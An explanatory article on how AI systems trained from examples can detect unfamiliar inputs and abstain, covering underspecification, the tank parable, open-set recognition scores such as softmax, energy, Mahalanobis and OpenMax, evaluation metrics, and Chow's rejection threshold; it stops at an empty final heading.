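# Abstention and open-set recognition when an AI's goal is defined only by examples

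## What it means to define a goal by examples

People can give an AI system a goal by writing down a rule or by showing it examples. An example, or exemplar, is a case that conveys what the person wants, such as a labelled photograph, a recording of an expert at work, or a picture of a finished job. Much of machine learning relies on examples because so many goals are hard to write as rules. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes the task of recognising cats in video, where writing the criterion by hand is difficult if not impossible, but a system can learn from labelled footage.

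Examples cover only some of the situations a system will encounter, and two lines of research deal with the rest. Abstention research is about when a system should decline to answer or act. Open-set recognition research is about building classifiers that sort inputs into known classes and reject those that belong to none. Both depend on knowing which situations the examples settle.

### Three ways to give the examples

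A labelled case is an input with the right answer attached. Someone who moves junk mail into a spam folder is labelling cases for an email filter.

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions an expert took in them. For example, a car collects demonstrations when it records the road ahead and the driver's steering. A system can copy the actions directly, or it can try to infer the driver's goal and pursue that, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

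Examples of successful outcomes show the end state and leave the method to the system. The owner of a household robot might give it a photograph of a laid table and tell it to make the real table match.

Labels leave open which feature of the input determined the label, while demonstrations leave open the aim behind the behaviour. For example, a driver who slows down near a school may care about the children, the speed camera or the car's suspension. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes this ambiguity as a well-known weakness of inverse reinforcement learning, and adds that people never get to demonstrate their attitudes towards many of the outcomes they care about.

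When the examples are outcomes, they leave open which property of the end state mattered, and whether looking right was enough. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 paper by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a hypothetical system trained to put food in a room. The trainers place various objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings from food as good. A fake sandwich that has the right weight and looks real from the camera's angle fits those labels as well as a real sandwich does.

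### Why examples leave the goal open

Eliezer Yudkowsky's standard illustration appears in *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on Arbital, a former website that explained ideas in AI alignment. Someone has a concept in mind and, when asked about seven numbers, says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances and 4, 14 and 28 are not. At least four rules fit all seven answers, but they classify new numbers differently.

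| Rule | 9 | 23 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd, between 3 and 19 | yes | no | no |
| Prime, between 3 and 19 | no | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | no | no | no |

"Prime", with no upper limit, also fits, and it includes 23 but excludes 9 and −1. Among the whole numbers from 1 to 28, the seven answers leave 21 numbers unlabeled. Each of those could be included or excluded, so 2^21 (about 2.1 million) rules fit. Exactly half of them include 9, so a learner that gave them all equal weight would have learned nothing about whether 9 belongs.

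So a learner has to prefer some rules to others, and that preference comes from its design, since the data cannot supply it. Learners are usually designed to prefer simple rules. This favours "odd", which includes −1 and 9^999 even though neither looks much like 3 or 19. A learner could instead prefer narrow rules, but the narrowest, "only these four", excludes everything new.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before some future time and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, every green emerald examined so far supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "all emeralds are green", yet the two rules give conflicting predictions for the first emerald examined after that time.

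This problem is practical as well as philosophical. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured it in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data similar to the training data. They retrained models while varying only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting values, and then ran stress tests on inputs designed to probe specific behaviours. In every application, models with equivalent ordinary scores performed differently from one another on the stress tests, whereas inputs that were simply harder would be expected to make them all worse together. Under the definition in *Predicting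 is not Understanding* (2022), the degree of underspecification depends on how many ways of fitting the data yield different predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution input is one that the process behind the examples would rarely or never produce. It can belong to a new class, or to a known class seen in new conditions. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, consider a vehicle's vision system that has learned to recognise cars in daylight. A bicycle fits none of the system's classes. A car at night should still be classified as a car, but the system may fail to recognise it.

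An input can also be unfamiliar because the rules that fit the examples disagree about it, as they do about 9. Such an input need not look strange. The number 9 sits between 5 and 13, in the middle of the examples, and the four rules in the table split evenly on it. The number 1,000 lies far outside their range, and all four exclude it because it is even. A system that measured only distance from the examples would flag 1,000 and let 9 through. (Agreement among four rules is no proof either, since "odd, or above 100" fits the seven answers too.)

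Statisticians describe such changes using probability distributions over an input x and its correct answer y. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution P(x, y) in use differs from the one behind the examples. In covariate shift, a special case, P(x) changes while P(y | x), the correct answer given the input, stays the same. Cars at night are the textbook example. The arrival of new classes is usually called semantic shift, though usage varies. Wang and colleagues at one point define semantic shift as a change in P(y | x) with P(x) fixed, which does not fit their own bicycle example, because pictures of bicycles change the mix of inputs. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that a shift in the labels naturally shifts the inputs too.

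The correct answers can also change while the inputs stay the same. When someone who used to delete property listings starts looking for a flat, the same emails arrive as before, but the filter's old examples now label the listings wrongly. Inspecting the inputs alone could not reveal this kind of change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that familiar-looking inputs do not guarantee familiar conditions for prediction.

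Covariate shift is the assumption that the mix of inputs can change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for research on accidents in machine learning, calls this assumption very strong and also untestable, because checking it would take correct answers for the new inputs, which a system in use lacks. If the assumption is false, the system can fail silently. Even if it is true, it does not supply the correct answer for an input that no example resembles.

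Telling the kinds of unfamiliar input apart matters because they call for different treatment. An engineer might clean up or discard a corrupted image, but retrain the system on a new class. Most detectors cannot make this distinction. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested several on models trained with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but the scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily, and using those scores to tell the kinds apart worked much less well. One reason is that, under mild conditions, any score that reduces an input to a single number has the same distribution for at least two different populations of unfamiliar inputs, so no test on that score can distinguish them.

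### The tank parable

The most popular illustration of how rules can fit the same examples but give different answers on new ones is a story in which the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network does well, even on photographs the researchers had held back for testing, but fails on a new batch. Someone then notices that in the original photographs, every picture with a tank was taken in sunshine and every picture without one was taken under an overcast sky, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

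The rules "contains a tank" and "is bright" both fit every example in the story. A photo of a tank under cloud would separate them, but the training set has none. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the wrong rule really does score better on the training data. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so the best-scoring rule had to use them. In the tank story, the right rule would have scored just as well as the wrong one.

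The story is probably not true. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), found it in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call it a "legend" and cite no source. A book by Hubert Dreyfus from the same year repeats it almost word for word without calling it a legend. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of retellings, which disagree about the decade, the country, the camera and the feature the network picked up. Accounts in the AI safety literature are also inconsistent. The 1992 article has tanks in sunshine and empty woods under cloud. Soares cites it with the weather reversed, and Taylor and colleagues cite it for a version with Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud.

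The tank story may have a real origin. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 that at a talk about half a century earlier he had suggested that a tank-detecting network had only learned to tell bright images from dim ones. Branwen conjectures that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work and that people later retold Fredkin's question as a finding. Nobody seems to have confirmed Fredkin's suspicion, and Kanal and Randall's processing appears to have removed overall brightness from the images anyway.

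In one documented case, Thomas Dietterich's laboratory photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, with different patterns on different days, and the classifier used the bubbles instead of the insects to tell the classes apart. Branwen still thinks the parable exaggerates the danger, since modern image networks train on varied photographs with randomly altered brightness and would be unlikely to make the mistake it describes. He seems right about brightness. The retraining experiments of D'Amour and colleagues are better evidence for the general problem because they do not depend on careless photography.

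### Noticing the ambiguity

Taylor and colleagues posed the task of catching such cases as a research problem, which they called "inductive ambiguity identification", where induction means inferring a rule from cases. They asked how to train a system to detect inputs whose classification the training data leave heavily underdetermined, and to notify its users of them. Given the tank photographs, the system should detect that they include no Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and ask its users about that case. It should find such gaps by itself and ask people questions only when necessary. After a certain period, it should make no significant mistakes. A low average error rate would not be enough, because a single error could be very harmful.

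One difficulty is deciding which gaps in the examples matter. Soares imagines a training set of happy people, rated highly, and suffering people, rated poorly. It could omit animatronic puppets that imitate happiness, because nobody thought of them. A careful system would notice that it has no data on whether a high rating requires a brain. But it would also lack data on many other things. Soares pictures it asking about wind patterns in the first week and elevation in the second, and reaching brains long after the programmers have lost interest.

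Asking the right sort of question is also difficult. Many learning systems already ask people about borderline cases. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes how that would go wrong in the tank example. A system that has learned to classify by brightness shows its user meaningless fields of pixels at middling brightness. The baffled user labels them "not tanks", and the system then counts only very bright pictures as tanks. This locates the edge of the brightness rule precisely but doesn't reveal that the rule is wrong. A useful question would have the user choose between the candidate rules, tanks and sunshine.

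In the number example, asking about 9 eliminates two of the four rules whatever the answer. If 9 is an instance, asking about 23 separates the remaining two; if it is not, asking about 7 does. But if the person meant "prime" with no upper limit, the answers would be no to 9 and yes to 7, and the system would settle on "prime, between 3 and 19". The mistake would not show until the system rejected 23. This method assumes realizability, meaning that the correct rule is among the system's hypotheses, the candidate rules it considers. Learners that answer only when all their remaining hypotheses agree also depend on this assumption. For the tank example, Taylor and colleagues suggest a classifier with a variable for how much light levels matter. Such a classifier would be uncertain when it should be, but they concede that having the right variables is "quite difficult in practice".

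A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that this is a problem of induction. The commenter argued that a fairly sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about the two candidate rules, so the remaining problem is getting it to care. The reply was that we can't assume a system has that ability while it is still learning from examples what a "user" is or what a user wants. The objection becomes stronger as systems get better at modeling people. Soares had partly anticipated it, remarking that such a system may already have the information it needs and that the difficulty is designing it to use that information correctly.

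A system that detects an unfamiliar input can do one of four things. It can extrapolate, applying its best rule anyway. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that has never seen a pet and tries to wash one with soap. It can abstain and give no answer. It can ask a person, if there is time and it is clear what to ask. Or it can fall back on a safe default, an action its designers judged tolerable in advance, such as backing away from the pet. Abstaining and defaulting are hard to separate for a machine in motion, because a car keeps moving even when its system gives no answer.

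The best response depends partly on how the input is unfamiliar. Extrapolating is often right for a car at night, because the correct answer is still "car", but it cannot give the right answer for a bicycle if "bicycle" is not among the available answers. Asking is most useful when the rules that fit the examples disagree, since one answer can eliminate half of them.

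## Measuring how far an input lies from the examples

A closed-set classifier must put every input into one of its known classes, even a bicycle that fits none of them. To abstain on the bicycle, a system needs a novelty score, which is higher for inputs unlike the examples, and a threshold above which it rejects the input as unknown. Choosing the threshold is a separate problem, and no threshold works well if the score ranks inputs badly.

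### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues began the formal study of open-set recognition in 2013 with *Toward Open Set Recognition*, which pointed out how much of the input space classifiers assign to each class. They were writing about support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. In their illustration, the boundary separates dogs from frogs and birds. Everything on the dog side is classified as a dog, however far it lies from the example dogs, so a raccoon can be labelled a dog.

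They called the region far from known examples open space, and argued that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a known label there. Open space risk is the fraction of a class's territory that lies in open space:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx ÷ ∫_{S_O} f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space that the classifier assigns to the class, and S_O is a large ball containing both O and the class's examples.

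Suppose inputs have two features, the dog examples fill a disc of radius 1, and S_O is a disc of radius 10. If a straight boundary assigns half of the large disc to "dog", the dog region has an area of 50π. All but π of that is open space, so the risk is 0.98. If S_O has a radius of 100, the risk rises to 0.9998. A classifier that accepts only a disc of radius 2 around the examples has a risk of 0.75 in both cases.

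Minimising this risk alone would favour a classifier that accepts almost nothing. Scheirer and colleagues therefore defined open-set recognition as finding the f that minimises R_O(f) + λR_ε(f), where R_ε measures errors on the training examples and λ sets how much those errors count. Their method adds a second boundary parallel to the first, which turns the dog half-space into a slab. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, note that a slab still extends without limit in the other directions. Later methods addressed this by making the probability of class membership fall with distance from the examples.

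Geng and colleagues also distinguish open-set recognition from the older idea of a classifier with a reject option. Such a classifier declines to label an animal that could be either a cat or a dog, but it still assumes every input belongs to one of the known classes.

Bendale and Boult (2016) observed in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that the 2013 definition specifies neither how to measure distance from the examples nor the space in which to measure it. Each of the scores below fills this gap differently.

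### Scores from the classifier's outputs

A neural network classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z_1, ..., z_K into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j)

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the network assigns to its most likely class. A low maximum suggests an unfamiliar input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this score on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A confidence value can be useless as a probability and still rank inputs fairly well. For example, when they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, but a randomly chosen digit still scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time.

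Softmax only compares the known classes with one another. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the score discards the overall size of the logits. The energy score keeps it:

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

T is a constant, usually 1, and higher energy means a less familiar input. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compare a familiar photograph with an unfamiliar picture of a house number. The two images have maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Liu and colleagues then tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 against six collections of unfamiliar images. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the network accepted 51% of the unfamiliar ones using softmax and 33% using energy.

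### Scores from distances

The other family of scores uses features instead of logits. Features are the list of numbers φ(x) that a network's inner layers, called the encoder, compute from an input x.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far φ(x) lies from the average of each class, allowing for how much the examples vary:

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

μ_c is the average of the features for class c. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary around their class averages, so a difference counts for less in a direction in which the examples already vary a lot. The score is the smallest d_c over all the classes. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes it at several layers of the network and combines the results.

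The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a single cloud of points around its average. Nearest-neighbour distance does not make this assumption, so it can handle classes of any shape. It measures how far a new input's features are from those of the k-th closest training example, or the average distance to the k closest. The system has to store the training examples' features and search through them.

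### A worked example

Suppose a space with two features contains three classes, with averages at (2, 0) for A, (0, 2) for B and (−2, 0) for C, and the examples in each class have a variance of 1 in every direction. The Mahalanobis distance is then the ordinary squared distance to the nearest average. If the classes are equally common, the best possible closed-set classifier has logits 2x₁, 2x₂ and −2x₁.

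| Input | Logits | Maximum softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), close to A | 4, 2, −4 | 88% | −4.1 | 1 |
| (1, 1), midway between A and B | 2, 2, −2 | 50% | −2.7 | 2 |
| (20, 10), far from everything | 40, 20, −40 | over 99.9999% | −40.0 | 424 |

Softmax assigns its highest confidence to (20, 10), the input that resembles none of the examples. If that input had to come from one of the three classes, A would be overwhelmingly likely. The Mahalanobis distance shows how implausible that assumption is, since only about 1 in 10^92 members of A would lie so far from the class mean. The energy score also wrongly rates (20, 10) as familiar, because the largest logit keeps growing with distance.

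The distance score can miss ambiguous inputs such as (1, 1). It barely separates (1, 1) from (2, 1), and more than a third of A's own members lie as far from A's average as (1, 1) does. Softmax does identify (1, 1) as ambiguous. A system that needs to catch both ambiguous inputs and inputs far from the examples therefore needs both kinds of score.

The toy classifier's far-away failure also occurs in a very common type of network, built from units that replace negative numbers with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives such a network's confidence in some class towards 100%. They conclude that no method working only on the classifier's outputs can catch these inputs. Pixels have a maximum brightness,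 so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially designed extra class to the network prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's OpenMax was an early attempt to use distance in computing a deep network's final probabilities. It replaces softmax in an already trained network.

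For each class, OpenMax averages the logits of the training examples that the network classified correctly. It then measures how far each of those examples lies from the average and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (the 20 largest in the original experiments). It uses only the largest distances because the goal is to tell whether a new input lies further out than the class's own outliers. The Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima.

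When a new image arrives, OpenMax measures its distance from the average of each of the highest-scoring classes and uses the fitted curve to estimate the probability that the image is an outlier for that class. It then moves part of the class's logit to a new class called "unknown". This share grows with the outlier probability and is smaller for lower-ranked classes. If the top class has a logit of 10, the outlier probability is 0.9 and the method is adjusting ten classes, then 8.1 moves to "unknown" and 1.9 stays. (The formula printed in the paper instead penalises inputs close to the average, which contradicts the method's stated purpose.) Finally, OpenMax computes probabilities over all the classes, including "unknown". It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

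Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with a network trained on 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test had 50,000 images from those categories, 15,000 from other categories and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but which networks classify with high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax did with its best threshold, a gain of about 4 percentage points.

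They also proved that OpenMax controls open space risk, but only in logit space. OpenMax can still accept an unfamiliar image if its logits land near a class average. They expected this to happen with unknowns closely related to a known class, such as a species of shark missing from the examples.

### Measuring how well a score works

An open-set system can make three kinds of error. It can accept an unknown input (false acceptance), reject a known one (false rejection), or accept a known one but give it the wrong label (misidentification). Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026) use these terms in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*. The common measures count these errors differently.

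AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random known input as more familiar than a random unknown one. Suppose three known inputs have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unknown ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The known input has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average. AUROC is convenient for comparing scores because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a system in use needs one.

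The false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95, is usually the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs. Some papers treat the unknowns as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of known inputs that the system rejects when its threshold is set to reject 95% of unknown inputs. The two versions can give quite different numbers for the same system.

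The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve measures whether accepted inputs get the right label, which AUROC and FPR95 do not. For every threshold, it plots the share of known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts. The area under the curve can't exceed the system's ordinary accuracy on known classes.

A system with a high AUROC can still accept many unknown inputs. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) reports a test in which a system identifies individual dwarf statues by finding the most similar reference photograph. The test used 1,691 photographs of known statues and 1,691 of unknown ones. The researchers made a statue unknown by removing its other photographs from the reference set. With DINOv3, a recent general-purpose image encoder, the AUROC was 0.926, but at a threshold that accepted 90% of the known statues, the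 system also named 21.6% of the unknown ones. With DINOv3's predecessor, DINOv2, the AUROC was only slightly lower, at 0.896, but the system named 38.3% of the unknown statues.

Many of those errors probably came from lookalikes. DINOv3's error rate fell to about one in thirteen when the score was instead the gap in similarity between the best-matching statue and the second-best.

### Better classifiers and better rejection

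For several years researchers built increasingly complex open-set methods and reported large gains over maximum softmax probability. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked how much of the gain came from better classifiers. They trained a small network with three methods on the standard benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones.

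They then tested many kinds of network trained on ImageNet. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown categories similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 in both cases. They explained that more accurate classifiers tend to be better calibrated, meaning that low confidence goes with a high chance of error, and that an unknown category is one source of low confidence.

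Vaze and colleagues therefore trained the baseline classifier for longer, with more varied images and other standard techniques, and used its largest logit as the score. On a benchmark with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, AUROC rose from the previously reported 0.577 to 0.830, above the 0.793 of the best specialised method. When they gave a leading specialised method the same improvements, it only matched the improved baseline on average across the benchmarks.

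They also criticised the benchmarks. In one, a system learns four classes of vehicle and then has to reject bees and porcupines, which it might do by noticing differences in colour or texture without having learned anything about vehicles. Their replacement, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, uses bird species, car models and aircraft variants, and grades unknown classes by how closely they resemble known ones. With the largest logit as the score, AUROC on birds was 0.883 for the easy unknowns and 0.793 for the hard ones, which are more like the known classes.

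The unknown classes' resemblance to the known ones mattered much more than their number. Scheirer and colleagues had proposed a measure of difficulty called openness, which depends only on how many classes appear in training and testing. In the ImageNet tests, increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered performance by about 0.6 points, while replacing easy unknowns with hard ones lowered it by 5 to 6 points.

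### Unknowns that resemble known classes

In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (May 2026) studied the mistakes most likely to cause trouble in practice, which involve unknown inputs that get high confidence. Many systems send only low-confidence cases to a person, so these unknowns may never reach a reviewer. Among unknown images for which the classifier's confidence is at least 90%, they measured the share that the system accepts. This section calls that share the confident acceptance rate.

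They used three collections from the Semantic Shift Benchmark: birds (100 known and 100 unknown classes), aircraft (50 of each), and ImageNet (500 known classes and 49,000 images from hard unknown classes).

On aircraft, maximum softmax probability with its default threshold accepted and correctly labelled 10.1% of the known aircraft when the encoder was ResNet-50, an older network. Its confident acceptance rate was 48.4%. With the stronger DINOv2 encoder, these figures rose to 49.5% and 86.9%. Energy showed the same pattern, with confident acceptance rising from 92.8% to 98.2%.

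Their explanation is that softmax divides all the probability among the known classes. If an unseen aircraft variant looks much more like one known variant than like the others, the known one gets nearly all the probability. Features that separate the known classes more sharply can make this worse.

The comparison does not hold the rejection rate fixed, and a system that gets only a tenth of known aircraft right is hardly a safer alternative. DINOv2 also did worse on aircraft than its reputation suggests. Chen and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a simple classifier on top. Judging by their acceptance figures, it labelled at most 78% of the known aircraft correctly. Vaze and colleagues had trained a ResNet-50 for the task and got at least 87% right. Their AUROC was 0.82 even on the harder unknowns, while DINOv2 with maximum softmax probability scored 0.65 on all the unknowns.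 So the older finding about accuracy and AUROC may well still hold. The newer work adds that a more accurate system can still make more of its mistakes with high confidence.

Chen and colleagues propose EGUR-A, a method that checks whether there is enough evidence to assign an image to its predicted class. The image must lie close to that class's examples and clearly closer to them than to those of any other class. Most of its nearest neighbours must belong to the class, and the class average must be closer to the image than any other class average. The weakest of these checks sets the local risk, which the method combines with a measure of how far the image departs from the known data as a whole. ViM, the strongest older score, relies mainly on that overall departure. Chen and colleagues compared the methods' confident acceptance rates, with each method set to reject the same share of known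 images.

| Images | Known images rejected | Maximum softmax | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Aircraft | 70% | 33% | 10% | 7% |
| ImageNet, hard unknowns | 24% | 85% | 36% | 34% |

The improvement over ViM is modest, and the system rejects many known images to achieve it. On aircraft, it rejects 70% of them to get confident acceptance down to 7%. On birds, EGUR-A has a lower AUROC than maximum softmax probability (0.806 against 0.852), so someone choosing by AUROC alone would pick maximum softmax probability, which makes more confident mistakes.

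The same difficulty appears outside photographs of objects. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) tests a system that identifies which AI model generated an image, using 17 known generators and 10 unknown ones at a time. Its average AUROC was 0.896 and the area under its OSCR curve was 0.875. The hardest unknowns to reject were mostly modified versions of known generators. When Midjourney 7 was among the known generators, the system also attributed most Midjourney 6 images to a known generator. But it accepted images from DALL·E 3 and Grok-2 as known with high confidence too, so a person's idea of which generators are related would not have predicted all the failures.

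### Which differences count

*Open Horizons*, a student project by Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), compared four scores on three frozen encoders, with six CIFAR-10 classes treated as known and four as unknown. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny were trained on labelled photographs, and CLIP on images paired with text. The table gives AUROC.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
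| Maximum softmax | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Energy | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Changing the encoder mattered far more than changing the score. The two distance scores were no better than chance on ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, but they were the best of the four scores on CLIP. Even on CLIP, the best score kept only 62% of the known images when the threshold was set to reject 95% of the unknown ones.

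This small experiment used only one choice of known classes, so it doesn't show that a large pretrained encoder is always best. The small network that Vaze and colleagues trained on six CIFAR-10 classes reached an AUROC of 0.936, averaged over five choices of classes. Pretraining also makes it less clear which categories are unknown. Vaze and colleagues found that one type of network rejected unknown categories unusually well, but its pretraining had included those categories. CLIP's training images very probably included ships and horses, which counted as unknown here.

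CLIP came last in the dwarf statue test, with an AUROC of 0.806. At the 90% threshold, the system named 67.4% of the unknown statues instead of abstaining. One plausible reason is that CLIP was trained on captions, which usually describe the kind of object in a picture. This helps it tell a ship from a dog but not one bronze dwarf from another.

The earlier number example shows why every score depends on how the inputs are represented. The instances were 3, 5, 13 and 19. On the number line, 9 is 4 away from the nearest instance and 97 is 78 away, so 97 looks much less familiar. If each number is instead represented by how many divisors it has, 97 is at distance zero, because it has two divisors like all four instances, and 9 is at distance one, because it has three. The distance formula is the same in both cases, so the reversal comes entirely from the change in representation. Choosing a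 representation amounts to taking a view on whether the person meant something like "prime" or something like "between 3 and 19", which the examples left open.

The person giving the examples rarely chooses the features, which come mostly from the encoder's earlier training on data that someone else collected for other purposes. If the encoder gives two inputs the same features, every score computed from those features is the same for both. Chen and colleagues concede that their method cannot separate unknowns that fully overlap with known classes. In the tank parable, a network whose features recorded only brightness would place a picture of a tank under cloud among the pictures of empty woods, with high confidence. To separate that picture from the others, the network would need features that register the tank rather than a better score.

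## Setting the threshold for abstaining

The right threshold for a score depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold for a system that knows the true probability of each class, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, while abstaining costs c whatever the input. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − p > c, which means

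p < 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the system should abstain when the top class has a probability below 0.8. If a photograph is a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, answering "cat" has an expected loss of 0.3, so abstaining is better because its loss is only 0.2. If the probability of a cat is 0.9, the expected loss from answering "cat" falls to 0.1, and the system should answer.

Suppose a system trained only on cars and lorries is shown a bicycle and assigns 0.97 to "car". Under Chow's rule the expected loss from answering is 0.03, so the system answers, and the actual loss is 1. Lowering c far enough to prevent this would also make the system abstain on every car it recognises with 97% confidence or less. The derivation of Chow's rule is sound, but it requires the true probability, and 0.97 is at best the probability of "car" given that the object is a car or a lorry. *Multiple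 Reject Thresholds* shows that even smaller errors in the estimated probabilities stop Chow's rule from being optimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Often nobody can put a number on c, as with Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver (*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). One alternative is to cap the error rate and answer as many inputs as possible. Another is to fix the share of inputs to answer, for example when a bank has only enough staff to review a fifth of its loan applications, and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, which gives the answer with the lowest expected cost and abstains when that cost exceeds a threshold.

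A system can keep its error rate under a 5% cap and still answer some inputs whose chance of error exceeds 5%, because the cap applies to the average. If half the inputs have a 1% chance of error and the other half have an 8% chance, the system can answer all of them with an average error rate of 4.5%.

### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. The table lists ten invented predictions, ranked by confidence. Each row shows the coverage and selective risk if the system answers that input and every input above it.

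| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.97 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 0.95 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 0.91 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.86 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.80 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.71 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.62 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Abstaining below 0.80 cuts the error rate from 30% to 14%. Raising the threshold to 0.97 increases the error rate to 33%, because the system loses four correct answers but still makes its high-confidence mistake. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the threshold never reduces accuracy if and only if there are no "inversion zones", bands of confidence where the system is right more often than it is above the band. Here, the band from 0.80 to 0.95 is an inversion zone. Unknown inputs that get high confidence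 can create these zones.

A perfect ranking would put the seven correct predictions first, so selective risk would stay at zero up to 70% coverage. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) attribute the shortfall from this ideal to five sources: inputs that don't determine the answer, a model too limited to learn the right rule, poor ranking, small samples, and a catch-all category that includes imperfect training and distribution shift.

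They also found that calibration, a popular remedy, does little. Calibration adjusts confidences so that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Most calibration methods only rescale the scores and rarely change their order. The curve depends only on that order, so squaring every confidence in the table would leave it unchanged. Calibration does matter for Chow's rule, which compares the confidence itself with 1 − c.

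*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) proves that thresholding the maximum softmax probability is optimal if, for every input, that probability equals the true chance that the prediction is correct. This condition is much stronger than calibration on average, and it fails for the bicycle.

### Answering only when certain

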